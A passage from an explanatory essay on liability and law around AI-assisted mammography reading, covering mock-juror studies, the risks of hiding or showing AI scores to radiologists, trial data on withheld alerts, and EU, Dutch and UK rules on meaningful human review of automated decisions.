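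The result is still weak evidence of what would happen in a courtroom, where jurors hear competing experts, see the scan and deliberate. More than half of the mock jurors also found against the radiologist who had read twice, so the second reading offers limited protection. The scenario covers only a case in which the AI was right. Nobody has tested how jurors would react to a log showing that the radiologist abandoned a correct first opinion after seeing a wrong score.

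Earlier experiments also suggest that disagreeing with an AI carries a legal risk. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, Grayson Baird of Brown University and his colleagues found in 2025 that people judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Telling people the AI's error rates softened this judgement. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards doctors who had accepted the advice.

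Many countries leave such questions to court-appointed experts rather than juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) extended the research to these legal systems and concluded, as the title indicates, that following the AI's advice can offer some protection there too.

These findings give doctors an incentive to accept whatever they are shown. A radiologist who recalls every woman the software flags will never have to explain a rejected flag, but healthy women will come back for unnecessary tests. Recording a first opinion may reduce this incentive slightly, because the radiologist can cite it when rejecting a flag in good faith.

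### Warnings that nobody saw

Hiding a score permanently creates a different legal problem. Suppose a hospital runs detection software on every mammogram but never shows the results to its radiologists. A radiologist clears a woman who turns out to have cancer, and her lawyer discovers that the software had flagged her mammogram. Because the radiologist never saw the warning, the lawyer is likely to ask why the hospital withheld it.

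There seems to be no court ruling on a hospital that withheld a program's flag from a radiologist, and the juror experiments do not cover this situation. In general, a patient suing for negligence has to show that the hospital acted unreasonably and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Withholding the flag might be reasonable if the hospital had good evidence that the display made its radiologists perform worse, or if it was part of an approved study. The patient would also need to show that a radiologist who saw the flag would have acted on it. That is far from certain, because the panels in Stockholm often dismissed flags that only the program had raised.

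The number of hidden warnings can be large. In the German study, the software generated an alert for 3,140 women in the control group, but radiologists did not see these alerts. In the AI group, the software generated 3,959 alerts, and radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert. The same proportion in the control group would be about 160 cancers. The radiologists there must have found some of these cancers without help, but probably not all.

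Most hidden alerts would have been false alarms, though. Of the 2,233 alerts that radiologists in the AI group saw, about one in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. A jury hearing only about the one correct alert might not realise this, so a hospital that withholds scores should record how often the scores are wrong. Baird's results suggest that such figures would influence jurors.

Hospitals cannot rely on AI results staying hidden. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. A hospital would also find it hard to claim that the AI's warning came too late. In the London deployment, the program typically finished 18 minutes after the mammogram, and the first human reading took place about two days later.

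The Leeds trial avoids much of the problem by running the software on its comparison group only after case collection ends, so there is no warning to withhold when the radiologists make their decisions. But the software may then flag women whom the programme cleared months earlier, and the researchers need to decide in advance whether to contact them.

The risk is smaller with hide-then-reveal or with separate reading followed by arbitration, because somebody normally sees a flag before the final decision. The same question could arise outside medicine, for example if a child came to harm after a county hid a high risk score from its screening team. Hiding scores in the Colorado trial was reasonable because nobody knew whether they would help. A county that kept hiding them after seeing the trial's results would find that decision harder to defend.

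### What the law asks of human reviewers

The European Union and the United Kingdom do not forbid hiding scores from reviewers, and neither appears to require it. The test under their rules is whether a person can understand the system's output and change the result, which is easier to meet if the reviewer eventually sees the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the radiologists in several experiments knew that the AI could be wrong and still followed it. Hiding the score at first would be a stronger safeguard, and Article 14 does not rule it out. But a reviewer who never sees the score cannot interpret or override it, so hiding it permanently fits the article poorly if the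 score still affects the outcome.

The Act comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rules on identifying people remotely, for example by face recognition. As passed in 2024, it requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. "Separately" suggests that the two should not simply confirm each other's answer, but both still know that the system proposed the match, so its answer can influence them.

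None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first group includes law enforcement systems and the second includes medical devices (National Law Review, 2026), so the duties will apply to mammography software from August 2028.

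European data-protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on Article 14 to explain when a human's part in a decision is meaningful. The authority warns that people accept an algorithm's output too quickly and may ignore their own observations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. It also notes that staff who are formally allowed to overrule an algorithm may face obstacles when they try. The authority completed its guidelines in July 2025, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) on the Dutch government's Digital Government website.

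In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The same test has applied in full to police and other law enforcement bodies since 5 February 2026, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft. In it, the ICO expects reviewers to be trained in the system's logic, outputs and limits, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

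The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, says that a process is not solely automated if someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it, which assumes that the person sees the result. Hide-then-reveal meets that description, and its log can help to prove that the reviewer did more than copy the score. Separate reading also meets it if an arbitrator considers each disagreement. The doubtful cases are those in which a fixed rule turns the model's flag into a decision against someone whatever the human reader thought, because a person has judged the case but nobody can alter the outcome.

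In an example from the ICO, an employer's software labels job applicants red, amber or green, and a manager is supposed to review all of them. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green applicants and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. If the software hid the labels until the manager had read each application and recorded an opinion, the manager could no longer skim the red ones. But the software saves time by letting the manager skim them. The ICO lets employers choose between a meaningful review of every applicant and automated rejection with legal safeguards, including the applicant's right to contest the decision. An employer without the staff to read every application would have to take the second option.
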